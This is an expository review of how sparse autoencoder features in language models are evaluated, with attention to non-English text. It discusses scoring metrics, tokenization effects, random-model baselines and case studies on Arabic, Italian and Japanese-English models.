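# Evaluating Sparse Autoencoder Features in Language Models Trained on Non-English Text

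## Sparse autoencoder features and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each piece of text it processes. The SAE learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally each feature stands for a single recognisable thing, such as legal vocabulary, a closing bracket or the past tense, so that a person can read the active features to learn what the model has represented at that point. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

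Researchers have no ground-truth list of the features inside a language model, so they judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by indirect scores. They developed most of these scores on English text, and a score that is reliable on English can be misleading on Arabic or Japanese for reasons that have little to do with the features. Telling a bad feature from a bad measurement requires some knowledge of how features arise and what each score computes.

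### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Early interpretability work tried to label neurons one at a time, but soon ran into trouble because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things and no short description fits them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes a single neuron that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Anyone who examined this neuron only on English text would have missed its response to Korean.

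The usual explanation is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can represent more than *d* concepts by giving them directions that overlap. Overlap causes interference when two such concepts are active together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this interference is tolerable as long as each concept is rare. Each concept's direction then involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, but it suggests searching for directions rather than neurons, and choosing them so that any activation can be rebuilt from only a few.

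### From activations to features

Researchers first run a body of text through the language model and save the activation at one chosen layer for every token. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which the model splits its input. Cunningham and colleagues mostly took their activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. This vector has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

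They then train two linear maps. The encoder turns an activation *x* of dimension *d* into a vector *h* of *m* feature strengths, with *m* much larger than *d*; the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of *x*:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space, and the matching entry of *h* is that feature's strength on the token. In the basic version training minimises

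$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a coefficient α, and it drives most strengths to zero. Doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its strength would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every dictionary direction.

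The L1 penalty has a known defect, shrinkage. It charges for every unit of strength, including the strength of features that ought to be active, so these come out too weak. Two alternatives avoid charging for strength. TopK keeps the *K* largest strengths on each token and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features in advance. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_j$ and lets a strength through unchanged if it clears the threshold:

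$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z_j) = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

TopK uses the same number of active features for every token, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term, while JumpReLU lets the number vary from token to token.

A two-dimensional example shows how TopK, JumpReLU and the L1 penalty differ. Suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the model produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). The direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 2 reconstructs it exactly. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gets strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If all three stay active, they add up to (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct value, because the directions overlap. TopK with *K* = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 both set the two weaker strengths to zero and leave the 2.0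 unchanged. Under the L1 penalty, with only (0.6, 0.8) active at strength *c*, the loss is (2 − *c*)² + α*c*, which is smallest at *c* = 2 − α/2. For α = 0.4, the strength is 1.8 and the reconstructed vector is 10% too short.

If (0.6, 0.8) is deleted from the dictionary and only one feature may be active, the best choice is (0, 1) at strength 1.6. The missing concept then shows up as a squared error of 1.2² = 1.44 out of 4.0. If two features may be active, (1, 0) and (0, 1) together rebuild the activation perfectly, so there is no error even though the concept still has no entry of its own. Similarly, if a language was rare in the SAE's training text, its concepts may appear as raised error or as odd mixtures of features that the SAE learned for other purposes.

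### Scores for the dictionary as a whole

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies a set of eight evaluations to more than 200 SAEs. Its core set contains the scores that almost every paper reports. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, and is often restated as the share of variance explained. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Features that never activate on the evaluation text are called dead. Dense features, which activate on nearly every token, tend to be hard to interpret.

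Another score measures what reconstruction does to the language model itself. Researchers splice the rebuilt activation into the model in place of the original and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. Write $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the ordinary prediction loss, $H^{*}$ for the loss with the SAE spliced in, and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the activation. The score is

$$\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

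so 1 means no damage and 0 means damage as great as wiping the layer out. With an ordinary loss of 3.0, a zeroed loss of 10.0 and a spliced loss of 3.35, the score is 0.95.

Reconstruction error and the loss score measure how much the dictionary preserves, not whether its features mean anything. Because both are averages over tokens, they can also hide poor results in an entire language. If 95 percent of the evaluation tokens are English with a loss score of 0.98 and 5 percent are Thai with a loss score of 0.60, the pooled score is about 0.96, which most readers would consider good.

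The count of dead features depends even more visibly on the text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports several counts for the same SAE, which has 131,000 features, on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On ten million tokens of RedPajama, a web-text collection, 15 percent of the features never activated when the text was cut into stretches of 256 tokens, and 5 percent never activated with stretches of 1,024 tokens. On the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1 percent even with the shorter stretches. A "dead" feature is therefore one that didn't activate on a particular sample, and a feature for Serbian verb endings will count as dead on any sample without Serbian.

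Sparsity also causes what Karvonen and colleagues call absorption, which none of these figures measures. Their example is a dictionary with one feature for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by encoding both facts in the "short" feature, and the general feature then doesn't activate on that word. In principle, the same could happen in a multilingual dictionary. A general feature for negation could fail to activate on Japanese negation because a feature specific to Japanese has absorbed it, and a researcher who looked only at the general feature would conclude that the model stores negation separately in Japanese. The SAEBench test for absorption would not detect this because it uses only tokens made of English letters. SAEBench covers other languages mainly through its probing tasks, some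 of which test whether a few features are enough to identify the language of speeches from the European Parliament.

Improving the traditional scores for sparsity and reconstruction has not reliably improved the other scores. Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to tell apart several SAEs designed mainly to improve reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did best on five of their eight measures but was slightly worse than its rivals on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

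### Labels, detection and fuzzing

Finding out what a feature responds to requires reading the text that activates it. For dictionaries of a hundred thousand entries, another language model nearly always does this. Paulo and colleagues built the pipeline that most later work copies or adapts. For each feature, they gave a labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, forty 32-token extracts in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. This cost about 200 dollars per million features.

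The labels depend on which forty extracts the model sees. If the extracts all come from the very top of a feature's activation range, the labels are specific but don't fit weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range produces labels that cover more but are sometimes too vague to be useful.

A feature's label is a guess, and it is scored by how well it predicts the feature's activity. In the older method, simulation, a judge model predicts the feature's strength on every token from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to compare SAE features with single neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical decompositions. The SAE features scored much higher in the early layers of their small model, but the lead shrank with depth and had almost disappeared in the final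 layer.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed lighter tests that treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the judge reads the label and a set of extracts and picks out those in which the feature is active on at least one token. In fuzzing, each extract has some tokens marked, and the judge picks out the extracts whose marked tokens activate the feature. Their comparison of methods used 100 active and 100 inactive extracts per feature, with the active ones spread evenly over the feature's range of activation strengths. Researchers report the result as accuracy or as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a random active example above a random inactive one. An area of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect score.

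Detection doesn't test whether a label identifies the token that activated the feature, so a label that gets the topic right but the trigger wrong can still score well. A label that names the right tokens but omits the context they need can score high on fuzzing and noticeably lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both methods. Neither works well for a feature whose consistent pattern is in the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma feature, with a detection score of 0.6, that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text.

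The scores agree fairly well with human judgment, though the evidence comes from one modest sample. Human raters graded 81 labels against about 700 extracts, and the rank correlation between their grades and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The scores are much less steady than those correlations might suggest. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one thing at a time: the evaluation corpus, the random draw of extracts, the labelling model or the wording of the label. They summarise stability with the intraclass correlation,

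$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and treat anything under 0.5 as poor. For detection on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, the ICC was 0.93 when only the wording of the label changed, 0.41 when the corpus changed and 0.07 when they merely drew new extracts from the same corpus. Fuzzing stayed below 0.5 everywhere. The choice of SAE design, which such scores are supposed to reveal, accounted for at most 11 percent of the variance.

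Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that detection is the most stable of their four metrics and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. That advice is sound, but fuzzing was the most stable of the four when only the random draw changed, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.35 on Pythia-160M and 0.16 on Apertus. An ICC also falls when features differ little from one another, so a low value need not mean that individual scores are noisy. Average detection on Pythia-160M changed little between corpora, from 0.655 to 0.688, yet the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce. It is therefore fairly safe to report an average over a few hundred features from a single run, but not to pick out a "best Japanese feature".

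Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because set-ups differ. Even within one language, two papers rarely measure detection in the same way. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) used 50 active and 50 random extracts of 32 tokens for detection and fuzzing, half as many extracts as Paulo and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues mixed top-activating, strength-weighted and random extracts and had GPT-4o mini judge them.

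### The random-model baseline

Excellent labels and high fuzzing scores do not by themselves show that an SAE has uncovered what the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens on entry) and randomized everything else. In a third, they used the models as they were before the first training step. They trained SAEs on all of these and labelled and scored 100 features from each.

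On the largest model, the fuzzing scores of trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. The overlap probably occurs because a random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that activates on one particular word, and a label such as "the word *however*" describes that feature perfectly.

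Heap and colleagues found a measure that separates trained models from random ones. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activation over distinct tokens, which is zero if all the activation falls on a single token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

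Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of this comparison on Pythia-1B and found that SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher on most measures. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unharmed. They warn that this measure does not compare well across models. Their result conflicts less with that of Heap and colleagues than it seems to, because many SAEBench measures test for particular knowledge, which a random network lacks, while Heap and colleagues looked mainly at labels and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues also used a freshly initialised model, and Heap and colleagues found that such models resemble trained ones less than scrambled versions of trained models do.

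Comparison with a random model matters more than usual for non-English text, because the language of a text is often visible in its tokens. A feature that activates on Cyrillic tokens will get a clear label and a high detection score whether or not the model has learned any Serbian. Without this comparison, "language features" that score well may only be detecting alphabets.

### Three bodies of text, four kinds of model

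Every evaluation of an SAE involves three bodies of text, which papers do not always distinguish: the text used to train the language model, the text used to produce activations for training the SAE, and the text researchers use to compute scores and collect extracts for labelling. Each can be in a different language or mix of languages, and a gap in any of them can result in a missing or poorly labelled feature. If the model was trained on almost no Arabic, there may be no Arabic concept to find. If the model has learned Arabic but the SAE's training text contained none, the concept exists in the model but the SAE has no feature for it. Measuring how much this matters in practice requires experiments that vary the SAE's training language. If only the evaluation text lacks Arabic, the feature exists but appears dead because nothing in that text activates it.

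For example, in the Apertus experiment, Van der Ben and colleagues scored a multilingual model mainly on the Pile, a mostly English collection, to match the SAE's training text. That choice is reasonable for a study of reliability, but the resulting scores provide almost no information about how well the SAE covers the model's other languages.

The features one can expect to find depend on the mix of languages in the model's training text. In a monolingual model, every feature belongs to one language, apart from the stray foreign text that any web collection contains. A bilingual model is trained on comparable amounts of two languages, which makes it the simplest place to test whether a concept has one shared feature or a separate feature for each language. A balanced multilingual model is trained on many languages, none of which dominates. An English-first model is also multilingual, but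 most of its training text is English. Many of the best-known open models are English-first, so their results need careful interpretation. If a concept's feature works better on English than on Japanese, this may reflect how multilingual models in general store concepts, or only that this model was trained on far more English.

### What tokenizers do to per-token scores

L0, the loss score, firing rates and fuzzing are all computed over tokens, but the amount of text in a token varies across languages. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The common byte-pair method starts from the bytes that encode the text and merges the sequences that occur most often in a sample. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, while scripts that were rare in the sample get few merges. These scripts also start with more bytes per character. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic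 letter two, and a Japanese or common Chinese character three. The Serbian word вода ("water") has four letters and eight bytes, so it can take from one to eight tokens. The Japanese character 水, with the same meaning, can take up to three.

Suppose a sentence takes 12 tokens in English and 36 in translation, and an SAE has an L0 of 40 in both languages, meaning that it activates an average of 40 features per token. The SAE is equally sparse in both languages by L0, but it uses 480 feature activations for the English sentence and 1,440 for the translation to represent the same content. Similarly, a feature that activates once in each version fires on 8.3 percent of the English tokens and 2.8 percent of the translation's tokens. It would count as English-specific under a rule that assigns a feature to a language when its firing rate there exceeds 5 percent, even though it behaves the same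 way in both.

Labelling also suffers because the labelling model and the judge have far less context. A window of 32 tokens holds around 25 English words at 1.3 tokens per word, but only eight words in a language that needs four tokens per word. In fuzzing, the marked token may be one byte of a three-byte character, which cannot be displayed or judged on its own. Tokenization also affects the entropy measure of Heap and colleagues, because a feature for a single word will look less tied to one token if the tokenizer always splits that word into three.

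Splitting characters into many tokens can also distort loss. Once the first bytes of a character are in place, the rest are often easy to predict, so the average loss per token can fall without the model being any better at the language. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by using parallel text, the same sentences in several languages, and counting per sentence instead of per token, but this does not restore the context that a fixed window cuts off.

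### Where SAE evaluation stands in 2026

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, is the broadest recent assessment of SAEs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over whether SAEs work to people testing different things under one name. They distinguish four kinds of success, each of which implies little about the others: the SAE recovers a structure known to be there, which can be checked directly only on synthetic data; its features have descriptions that predict when they activate; its features correspond to computations the model really performs; and its features are useful for some task.

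They grade the evidence for each kind of claim. Support for a label is weak if it rests on a few selected extracts, and moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples. Detection and fuzzing with random negatives belong roughly in the moderate category. Stronger support requires hard negatives, which are chosen to resemble the positives, and a check that the label does not fit neighbouring features equally well. In multilingual work, the choice of negatives could determine the result. For example, if the label "Japanese text about cooking" is tested against random extracts that are mostly English, the judge can score almost perfectly just by spotting Japanese, which leaves the cooking part untested. Using Japanese text on other subjects and recipes in other languages as negatives would test both parts of the label.

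Causal tests need similar care. To see what a feature does, researchers change its strength and watch the model's output, and the easy way is to put the SAE's edited reconstruction back into the model. That also throws away whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error and adding only the intended change:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(h' - h)$$

where *h* and *h′* are the feature strengths before and after the edit. If nothing changes, the model gets its original activation back. On a language that the SAE reconstructs badly the discarded error is larger, so the easy method would exaggerate the apparent effect of every feature there.

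Evidence that SAE features are useful is mixed, and the result often depends on the baseline. The survey cites CLaS-Bench, which tests steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language, across 32 languages. Steering with the plain difference between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while a direction built the same way from SAE features scored 42.3. SAEs were available at only five of the model's layers, so the gap can't be attributed to dictionary quality alone. Even so, SAE studies of language control need to include the plain method as a baseline.

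Only fifteen of the 138 studies consider linguistic structure, and it is the main topic of eight. Fourteen of the fifteen describe features, thirteen edit features or build something with them, and one traces how features depend on each other. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that script, tokenization and the frequency of grammatical constructions can each change what an SAE learns. They ask researchers to vary these factors deliberately and to report results for each language instead of a single average.

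## An Arabic model trained on translated children's stories

A model that has learned only one language is the simplest case outside English, because the SAE's dictionary entries aren't divided between languages. *Improving Language Models Trained on Translated Data with Continual Pre-Training* (Boughorbel, Parvez and Hawasly, 2024) gives an early example in Arabic. Developers who are short of Arabic text often machine-translate English text and train on that. The researchers wanted to know what a model picks up from the translation, and whether further training on a small amount of good Arabic can correct it. They trained one SAE on the model before this further training and one after, and compared the features.

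### What the models picked up from the translation

TinyStories is a collection of 2.2 million English stories, each about 200 words long, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for children of three or four. The language is so simple that very small models can learn to write coherent stories from it. Boughorbel and colleagues translated the collection into Arabic with NLLB-3B, an open translation model with three billion parameters. They chose a model of this size partly because it runs on one ordinary GPU and partly to imitate the medium-quality translation that developers use on large collections.

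The seven models trained on the Arabic stories had between 1 million and 33 million parameters, and their tokenizer was trained on the same text. The tokenizer's vocabulary size had a large effect on grammar scores, which GPT-4 assigned to story completions on a scale from 0 to 10. The 33-million-parameter model scored 6.83 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 2.97 with 8,000 and 3.02 with 85,000. Shrinking the model to 1 million parameters lowered the score less, to 4.37.

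The translated stories had two faults. The characters had English names such as Tim, and NLLB-3B often kept the English word order for quoted speech. English can put the quotation before the speaker, as in "I'm happy!" said Tim, but Arabic puts the speaker first, as in Said Tim: "I'm happy!" The models learned the English order from the translations.

To address this, Boughorbel and colleagues paid 100 dollars to have Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, write 20,000 stories directly in Arabic, equal to about 1 percent of the original data. Each prompt had a 0.6 probability of asking for dialogue, so roughly 12,000 of the new stories should contain some. They then continued training their model on only these stories.

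GPT-4's scores for the 33-million-parameter model rose slightly, from 6.83 to 7.08 for grammar, from 7.01 to 7.21 for creativity and from 7.20 to 7.26 for consistency. Each score is an average over 88 completions, two for each of 44 prompts. A 28-million-parameter model that wasn't trained on the new stories scored higher on creativity (7.32) and consistency (7.28). Boughorbel and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 judged complex Arabic less well than English. A grammar score doesn't measure names or the order of reported speech separately, so they used SAEs to study those.

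### The two sparse autoencoders

Boughorbel and colleagues observed the better stories and the changed features in different models. GPT-4 graded a four-layer model before and after continued training on the new stories, and that model's scores rose. They used SAEs to examine a two-layer model of about the same size, whose English counterpart other researchers had already studied with SAEs. The two-layer model scored 6.52 for grammar and 7.00 for consistency before the continued training, but they give no score for it afterwards.

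Both SAEs use the basic design with an L1 penalty. They are trained on activations from the last MLP layer, the feed-forward block that follows attention in the model's second layer. Boughorbel and colleagues sampled the activations of 128 tokens from each stretch of training text and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many stories. The dictionary is 16 times as large as the activation vector. They describe that vector both as the MLP's output and as its values just after the SiLU nonlinearity, which comes a step earlier. The output is more likely, since its 1,024 dimensions would give 16,384 features and the highest feature number they mention is 14589.

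The paper reports no L0, reconstruction error or detection score for either SAE, so a reader can't tell how much of the model's activity the features capture. Its evidence comes only from which tokens the features promote and from reading individual features.

### Token set enrichment analysis

Token set enrichment analysis starts from the tokens a feature makes more or less likely to come next, whereas detection and fuzzing start from the text that activates the feature. It suits features whose pattern lies in the output, like Paulo and colleagues' feature for words about reputation. Bloom and Lin (2024) introduced the method in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* and tried it on GPT-2 small.

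The calculation begins with a feature's logit weights:

$$w = W_U\,W_{\text{dec}}[f]$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}[f]$ is the direction of feature *f*, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activation into a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. If we ignore the normalisation step just before the unembedding, each entry of *w* is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to one token's logit.

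The researcher then ranks the whole vocabulary by these weights, from the most promoted token to the most suppressed, and chooses a set of tokens to test, such as first names. If the feature promotes names, they will crowd the top of the ranking. To measure the crowding, one walks down the ranking with a running sum that goes up at every token in the set and down at every other token. Geneticists developed this procedure to find out whether the genes of one biological process cluster in a ranked list. For a vocabulary of *N* tokens and a set *S* of *m* tokens, the step at rank *k* in the form given by *SomaModules*, a paper on protein data, is

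$$x_k=\begin{cases}\dfrac{|w_k|^p}{\sum_{j\in S}|w_j|^p} & \text{if token } k \text{ is in } S\\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{N-m} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every token in the set counts equally when *p* = 0, and tokens with large weights count for more as *p* increases. *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* defines the enrichment score as the running sum's greatest distance from zero. Bloom and Lin describe the walk but don't state the value of *p*.

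Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, with names at ranks 1 and 3, and *p* = 0. Each name raises the sum by 1/2, and each of the other eight tokens lowers it by 1/8. The sum goes to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.875, then falls by 0.125 per token to zero at rank 10. The score is the peak, 0.875. If the names were at ranks 9 and 10 instead, the sum would drop to −1 before recovering, and the score would be −1, indicating a feature that suppresses names.

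Three of the 45 possible placements of two names among ten tokens give a score of at least 0.875, so if one tested 16,384 features on such a small vocabulary, about 1,100 would reach that score by chance. The highest score expected by chance is far lower for sets with hundreds of names. Even so, geneticists normally estimate how many of their hits are false, and Bloom and Lin acknowledge that they skipped this step. They advise using the scores to find features worth a closer look.

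Boughorbel and colleagues single out features whose scores for English and Arabic names differ by at least 2 points, although the raw score can't exceed 1. They probably used a rescaling from the code that accompanies Bloom and Lin's post. *SAE tutorial*, by the Korean blogger 이게될까 (2024), reproduces that code with notes. Its scatter plot of boys' and girls' names shows −ln(1 − score) instead of the score, and labels the features whose two values differ by more than 2.9. On this scale, a score of 0.875 becomes 2.08. The logarithm stretches the top of the range, so a gap of 2 can separate 0.875 from 0.07, but also 0.98 from 0.85. In the second case the feature promotes both kinds of name strongly, and calling it biased towards one of them would overstate the difference.

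Logit weights also omit a feature's indirect effects through later layers, which *Query Lens*, a newer method, includes. The omission matters much less in the Arabic study than it did for Bloom and Lin, who worked at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, because the Arabic study's features are taken after the last MLP, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain.

### English and Arabic names

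Boughorbel and colleagues built two token sets from 600 common English and Arabic first names and plotted every feature's English score against its Arabic score. In the SAE from before the continued training, most features whose scores differed by 2 or more scored higher for English. In the SAE from after it, only one feature had a difference that large. They conclude that the new stories corrected the cultural bias.

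The plots fit that conclusion, but they measure how unevenly individual features promote names, not how often the model produces an English name. A model whose features promoted all names equally would show no gap, yet it could still name most of its characters Tim for some other reason. Boughorbel and colleagues mention that the generated stories also shifted, but they give no count. Counting the names in a few thousand stories from each model would have tested the claim more directly, without an SAE.

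The choice of tokens also makes the position of any single point hard to interpret. Enrichment works on single tokens, and the tokenizer learned its vocabulary from the translated stories, which were full of English names in Arabic letters. Many Arabic names were probably too rare there to get their own token. Bloom and Lin found something similar in English. One of their features promotes girls' names and fires especially strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokenizer has split in two, such as the "ole" of "Carole". Some names, such as Sara and Adam, are also common in both languages, which blurs the contrast. These problems don't explain the change between the two plots, since the tokenizer stayed the same.

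A high score can also mislead about what a feature does. Bloom and Lin found a feature that scored high for boys' names and low for girls' names. When they looked more closely, it seemed to fire mostly on punctuation after "he" or "his", and it promoted words like "Mr" as well as names. The score helped them find a feature related to gender, but "promotes boys' names" would have been a poor label for it.

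### Reported speech and the reading of dashboards

Word order is harder to represent as a set of tokens. In the English order, the speaker's name often ends the sentence, while in the Arabic order a colon and the quotation follow it. Boughorbel and colleagues therefore made a set of English and Arabic names at the end of a sentence, scored all features on it, and inspected the three highest-scoring features from each SAE by hand.

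They read each feature from its dashboard, a one-page display. A histogram shows the distribution of the feature's nonzero activations, and a list below it gives the tokens whose logits the feature raises and lowers most. The rest of the page holds extracts from the stories, taken from several intervals of the feature's activation range, not only the top. Shading shows how strongly the feature activates on each token, and underlining shows whether the model's prediction of that token was better (blue) or worse (red).

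Feature 14589, from the SAE trained before the continued training, activates on forms of the verb "say" that follow a quotation, which is the English order. Boughorbel and colleagues say this feature helped them discover the fault. They report that the top three features from the SAE trained afterwards activate on correctly ordered speech.

They print a dashboard for only one feature from the later SAE, a different one, numbered 3144 in their text and 3114 in their caption. It activates on a verb meaning "called" and promotes Arabic names, as in "a boy called Ahmad." They offer it as an illustration of both corrections. It illustrates the correction for names well but the one for word order poorly, because an Arabic sentence can end in a name after "called", and the feature gives no information about what the model writes after "said". The token set picks up any name at the end of a sentence,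 whatever the verb.

Reading features by hand has an advantage in a language that judge models handle poorly, because anyone who knows Arabic can see that a verb is on the wrong side of a quotation without relying on a labelling model's description. But six features are very few out of two dictionaries of this size, and Boughorbel and colleagues do not mention hiding from the reader which model each feature came from.

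### Comparing two separately trained dictionaries

Both tests compare feature lists from two SAEs, but the entries are not matched, so feature 50 in the later SAE is not a changed version of feature 50 in the earlier one. The tests also don't show that feature 14589 disappeared, only that none of the three features Boughorbel and colleagues read was like it. SAEs trained separately on the same data can learn different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Some of the difference between the two plots of names might therefore have appeared even if the model had not changed.

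The text used to train each SAE could also contribute to the difference. Boughorbel and colleagues write only that the activations came from "the training data". If the later SAE was trained on activations from the Command R+ stories and the earlier one on activations from the translations, their features would differ partly because of the different stories.

Some fairly easy controls would have helped. Training two SAEs on the unchanged model from different random starts would show how much the number of lopsided features varies by chance. Training the model on 20,000 more translated stories instead would show whether the good Arabic or merely the extra training made the difference. If feature 14589 produces the English word order, setting it to zero should make that order rarer in the stories. As it stands, the study gives good evidence that SAE features can expose a specific fault of translated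 text, but much weaker evidence that they can measure how well that fault has been repaired.

### An Italian model with automatic labels

SAE work on models built for a single non-English language is still uncommon, although some researchers have proposed comparing separately trained monolingual models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Partially Interpretable Features in Italian Small Language Models*, Bondielli, Passaro and Lenci (2025) studied Minerva-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. They call it natively Italian, which does not necessarily mean that it was trained only on Italian text. They trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 features per layer and 32 active features per token on six billion tokens of Italian web text, which took about eight days on a single GPU.

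Unlike Boughorbel and colleagues, they reported activity statistics and had a language model write and test the labels. On 20 million tokens of Italian Wikipedia, 72 percent of the features at layer 2, 95 percent at layer 8 and 85 percent at layer 14 activated at least once. They suspect the figures are low partly because Wikipedia is less varied than the web text the SAE was trained on. At layer 2, 12.4 percent of the features were strongly tied to a single token, compared with about half a percent at the two deeper layers.

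To label the features, they followed the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues but used a much smaller model, a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, as both labeller and judge. They sampled 2,000 features per layer and ran everything twice, once with English instructions and once with Italian. The judge saw five extracts at a time, each equally likely to be active or inactive, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Average accuracy over the three layers ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 with English instructions and from 0.64 to 0.69 with Italian.

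The features and the Italian extracts were the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the labeller and the judge. It does not show that the Italian labels are better. With Italian instructions, the judge correctly identified fewer of the active extracts and failed to return an answer in the required form three times as often. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that the Italian labels may be broader and poorer, and that the malformed answers are a sign that the model struggles with Italian. An accuracy of 0.55 at one layer could mean that the features are obscure or that an 8-billion-parameter judge is not capable enough for the task, and the experiment has no stronger judge or human rater to determine which.

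## Japanese and English features during the training of LLM-jp

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, can show whether a bilingual model first learned features shared by both languages or features specific to each. LLM-jp, a family of open Japanese-English models from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, suits this kind of study because its developers release the checkpoints.

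The first version of this study, *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, March 2025), trained SAEs on six checkpoints of one model and sorted some of the features by hand. The second version, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, November 2025), replaced the hand sorting with computed scores and covered five models and all their layers.

### The models and their autoencoders

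The five models have between 150 million and 3.7 billion parameters. Both versions describe a training corpus with 950 billion tokens of English, 592 billion of Japanese and 114 billion of program code, plus about a billion of Korean and Chinese. But LLM-jp's model card lists about 1,007 billion Japanese tokens, and its rows add up to its stated training total of 2.1 trillion tokens. LLM-jp probably trained the models on some of the Japanese text more than once. If so, the models were trained on about as much Japanese as English, which makes them a better test of shared features than an English-first model such as Gemma, even one trained further on Japanese.

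All the SAEs use TopK and have 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on each token. They were trained on equal amounts of Japanese and English Wikipedia. The November paper used 50 million tokens of each language for training and 5 million of each for evaluation. Training one SAE took 10 to 90 minutes on a single GPU. Inaba and colleagues count 1,572 combinations of model, checkpoint and layer in slides for a talk on the paper.

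The SAEs received only about the first 64 tokens of each article. Encyclopedia articles open in a standard way, with a name, some dates and a definition, and many of the features shown in the preprint reflect this. One activates on phrases that define a term, and another on descriptions of how far an airport is from a town. These openings are also similar in Japanese and English, so features shared between the languages may be more common here than they would be in novels or conversation.

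### A hundred features sorted by hand

The preprint studies layer 12 of 24 in the 1.8-billion-parameter model. It uses checkpoints from step 10 to the last step, 988,240, each about ten times as far into training as the one before. For every feature, Inaba and colleagues collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. They counted a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of this text was in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

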